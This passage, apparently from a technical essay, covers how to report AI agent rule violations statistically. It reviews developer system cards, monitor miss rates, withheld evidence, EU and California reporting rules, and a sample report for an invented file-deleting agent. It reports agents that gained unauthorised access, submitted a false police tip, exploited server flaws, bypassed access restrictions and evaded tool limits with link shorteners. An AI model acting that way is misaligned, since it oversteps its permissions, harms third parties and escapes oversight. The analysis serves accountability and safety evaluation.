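People can also disagree because they apply different thresholds. For an attack on strangers, a limit of one in 10,000 runs may seem more fitting than 1%. A system that just meets this stricter limit has a 0.4% chance of failing at least once in 43 independent runs, so a single failure would be strong evidence of a violation.

That calculation is valid for someone who had planned to look at those 43 runs, but not for someone who heard about them because one failed. If 1,000 teams each ran such a test on systems that just met the limit, about four would see a failure, and those four would be the ones in the news. Nine failing runs in a single test are much harder to explain by chance, even if faulty instructions made some of them more likely.

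## How violations are reported

A probabilistic model checker and a program that lists failing paths can together report a violation in a few lines. For the three-state coding agent, the report contains the chain, the requirement P≤0.01(failure) and seven paths with a total probability of 1.04%. A report based on sampled runs has to be longer, because a failing transcript doesn't come with a probability.

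| | Counterexample from a known model | Report from sampled runs |
|---|---|---|
| System | A Markov chain | Model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings and safeguards |
| Requirement | A formula over labelled states | A sentence, and a judge to apply it |
| Threshold | Part of the formula | A limit, and the date someone set it |
| Evidence | Failing paths | Failing runs, and the number of all runs |
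| Strength | Total probability of the paths | An interval or p-value, valid for a stated test plan |
| How to check it | Add up the probabilities | Read the transcripts, or run the system again |

### What developers publish

Anthropic explains in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes a system card with each model, a risk report every three to six months and, increasingly, separate reports on particular behaviours. The figures in such documents mostly describe how often a model misbehaved. The documents usually don't give a limit for how often is acceptable, so readers have to supply their own.

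Readers can judge the precision of a reported violation rate only if they also know the number of runs. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports 73 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, so a reader can calculate a 95% interval of 0.11% to 0.17% for the flag rate, assuming the tasks were independent. OpenAI also reported a 0.0% rate of destructive actions by GPT-5.6 Sol with a written policy. That result would rule out rates above about 3% if it came from 100 runs, and above about 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

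The confidence interval also depends on whether the runs are independent. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of 500 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios. The interval is 56% to 64% if the runs were independent, and 50% to 70% if the five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. Both intervals are far above a 1% limit, but such a difference could determine whether a model that failed in 2% of runs is judged to exceed that limit.

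Test settings can affect the reported violation rate more than the choice of model does. According to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview, that model failed 0.8% of the time on one test of destructive actions, but took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time in another, where the testers used a prefill (text placed in the transcript for the model to continue). Someone could quote either figure as "the destructive-action rate of Mythos Preview". Anthropic does better on this point in its account of the Institute's July test, which reports nine failing runs out of 43 and states that internet access was on and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

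The same notes report that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a run, so the rate per run could be much higher.

One incident can involve several runs, so a reported violation rate depends on which is counted. In July, Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access in a search of 141,006 runs (Fortune, 2026), and these involved six runs (Virtualization Review, 2026). The rate is about one in 47,000 if incidents are counted and about one in 23,500 if runs are counted.

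When a company searches its records for violations, the search's miss rate belongs in the report because the search determines which violations are counted. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed only those that a first scan had flagged, so it could not catch failures that the scan missed. As a check, Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again. If the search missed more than 53% of such incidents, it would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all four. This bound is loose and assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to find as known ones.

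Transcripts let outsiders check the judge's decisions. Anthropic released one from its September investigation so that other researchers could build on the analysis. With one transcript, researchers can dispute Anthropic's interpretation of that run, but they can't check a violation rate.

### Conclusions that rest on withheld evidence

Risk reports also contain judgements that no single count can settle. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Failure counts can test such a rating only after someone specifies the failure rate it represents.

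METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

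This can happen without anyone publishing a false figure. Suppose a monitor caught 70 of 100 known failures. The company publishes 40 of the cases, 36 of which the monitor caught, and withholds the other 60, 34 of which the monitor caught. Every published case is genuine, but a reader would put the monitor's success rate at 90% instead of 70%. The company may have good reason to withhold a case, such as a security hole that someone could still exploit, but it can publish the total number of failures and the number caught.

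An outside reviewer can also tell readers how much the withheld information matters. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) separated the public evidence from the non-public evidence it had used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also states that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, since they cannot see the redacted information.

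Reviewers may also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR didn't think the report adequately supported its February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Similarly, a test with too few runs shows neither that an agent complies with a requirement nor that it violates it.

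Some runs leave nothing for a reviewer to examine. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, lists among its sections an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The monitor misses every violation in such runs, so a rate based on its flags should exclude them from the total.

### Failures that surface late

A count of failures includes only those found so far. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty.

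Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then, and that they found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that the police complained that the company took months to inform them.

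The tip could stay hidden partly because it did little damage. No detective followed it up, so no one outside Anthropic had a reason to complain. Harmless failures are likely to become known later than harmful ones, or never, but they can be just as informative about how often the model breaks a rule.

Delays in finding failures also make recent periods look better than they were. If failures occurred at a steady rate and each took 81 days to find, a report at the end of a 90-day quarter would include only those from the first nine days, about a tenth of the total. Anthropic's earlier search was also incomplete. In July, the earliest known case of unauthorised access dated from April, but in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found one from January. A report should therefore give the date of the last search, and its authors should update the count when they find more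 cases.

Anthropic published the false tip on 9 October together with other unintended actions, which Anthropic sorts into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching pages

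The company considers these less severe than the cases of unauthorised access and says the ones found so far had minimal impact. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it limited the detail it gave for the same reason. The report is good evidence that each kind of action happens, but it can't show how often without the number of comparable runs. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but these could have come from 20 failing runs or from two.

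### What triggers a legal duty to report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to track and report such incidents. The code of practice for those models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has its own list of "critical safety incidents" for developers of the largest models.

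| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Harm |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Harm, or a breach |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Harm |
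| SB 53 | A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same | An event |

An incident can qualify under the last row without any injury, but deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out doesn't count. The threshold for "catastrophic" is also high, since SB 53 uses the word only for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

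None of these triggers depends on a failure rate. If a coding agent with a 1% limit deleted the wrong files in 5% of runs on test machines, it would break the limit, but the company would have no incident to report. The company could have to report a single deletion that shut down a power station within two days, even if the agent failed only once in ten million runs. China's standard for generative AI services comes closer to regulating a rate, because it sets pass marks on fixed numbers of questions.

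This division makes some sense, because a regulator who hears of a disaster needs to act before anyone has estimated a rate. But frequent small failures can be the best warning of a large one, and when the duty to report depends on harm, the company can choose whether to report them. The deadlines in the code and in SB 53 also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, so a report can be on time even if the failure went unnoticed for 81 days.

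Accounts of the White House's response to Anthropic's October report differ. Prokerala describes a directive for AI firms to secure their systems. Cross reports a demand that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents, which would require disclosure even if the behaviour did no harm.

### Standard forms for flaws and evaluations

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a standard form that outsiders could use to report flaws in AI systems, modelled on the way security researchers report software bugs. The form asks for the system and its version, when the flaw occurred, a description, the policy it violates, and how to reproduce it. For flaws that show up statistically, the form also asks for examples and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. Most complaints about agents lack that argument. A user whose photographs have disappeared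 can fill in nearly everything else, and the developer can supply the missing evidence by repeating the request.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts instead with planned tests. Its draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, published in January 2026, recommends that evaluators quantify their statistical uncertainty, share the details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. A companion document, AI 800-3, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of questions they represent. For the coding agent, that is the difference between a fixed list of prompts and prompts drawn from users' requests.

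Companies that sign the EU code of practice commit to giving the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples guard against companies choosing flattering examples, but they seldom contain rare failures. If 2% of runs violate the requirement, five transcripts have only a 9.6% chance of including a violation. A report on a violation therefore also needs examples drawn at random from the failing runs.

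### A violation report for the file-deletion agent

All the details below are invented. The test uses the plan of 1,000 runs with a critical count of 16 from "Testing a requirement with runs sampled on demand".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | In at most 1% of runs, averaged over users' requests, the agent deletes files outside its working folder without the user's permission. The operator set this limit on 1 September 2026. |
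| System | Coding agent 2.3, with the attached prompt and tools. Temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Sandbox and approval requests off. |
| Inputs | 1,000 different requests, drawn at random from October's logs: 860 bug fixes, 90 upgrades and 50 requests to free disk space. One run on each. |
| Environment | A fresh copy of the same virtual machine for every run. |
| Test plan | Fixed on 30 October: 1,000 runs, and a violation if 16 or more fail. False alarm probability 4.8% at a rate of 1%; 85% chance of catching a rate of 2%. No other requirements tested. |
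| Judge | A script compared each disk before and after the run and flagged 31 runs. Two engineers read these and confirmed 24 failures. In the other seven, the agent had deleted only its own temporary files. The engineers found no failures in 200 unflagged runs chosen at random. |
| Unfinished runs | Twelve runs reached the time limit without a forbidden deletion and count as clean. |
| Result | 24 failures in 1,000 runs, or 2.4% (95% interval 1.5% to 3.6%). **The agent violates the requirement.** |
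| By request | Bug fixes 5 of 860, upgrades 4 of 90, disk space 15 of 50. |
| By cause | Redefined the home-directory variable, 14; could not find its target and chose another, 7; misread a path, 3. |
| Retest | One disk-space request that had failed, repeated 20 times under a plan that required two failures: 6 failed (95% interval 12% to 54%). |
| Examples | One failing transcript from each cause, chosen at random. Auditors can read the other 21 and the 976 clean ones. |
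| Withheld | Users' names and file contents. An outside reviewer saw them and found nothing that affects the verdict. |
| Harm and dates | No user lost files in the test. Tests ran from 2 to 4 November; the operator told the developer on 5 November. |

The breakdown by request lets a reader estimate the rate for a different mix of requests. If disk-space requests made up only 1%, upgrades 9% and bug fixes 90%, the estimated rate would fall to about 1.2%. That is still above the limit, but no longer by enough to be convincing evidence that the system violates the requirement.

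With 24 failures, it matters little whether the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand. A tester who had chosen the bet on 2% against 1% before starting, and looked after every run, would have ended with a stake of about 830, far above the 20 needed to declare a violation. With 16 failures, the verdict would depend entirely on the test plan.

Other kinds of evidence fit the same form, though they fill different fields:

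| Evidence | What goes under "Result" | What changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Paths in a known Markov chain | The paths and their total probability | "System" contains the chain and the source of its probabilities. "Test plan" stays empty. |
| Token probabilities | Exact lower and upper bounds | "System" needs the exact sampling settings, and "Inputs" names the prompt. "Judge" states whether a failing prefix always stays failing. |
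| Recorded transcripts | Failures, total and p-value | "Test plan" explains which logs the analyst used and why. "Unfinished runs" may decide the verdict. |
| Importance sampling | The weighted estimate and its error | "Test plan" describes the proposal and when the tester chose it. |
| A clean result | The upper bound on the violation rate | "By cause" and the failing examples stay empty. |
| A single incident | One confirmed failure, with no rate | "Examples" and "Harm and dates" hold most of the evidence. "Retest" is where a rate could come from. |
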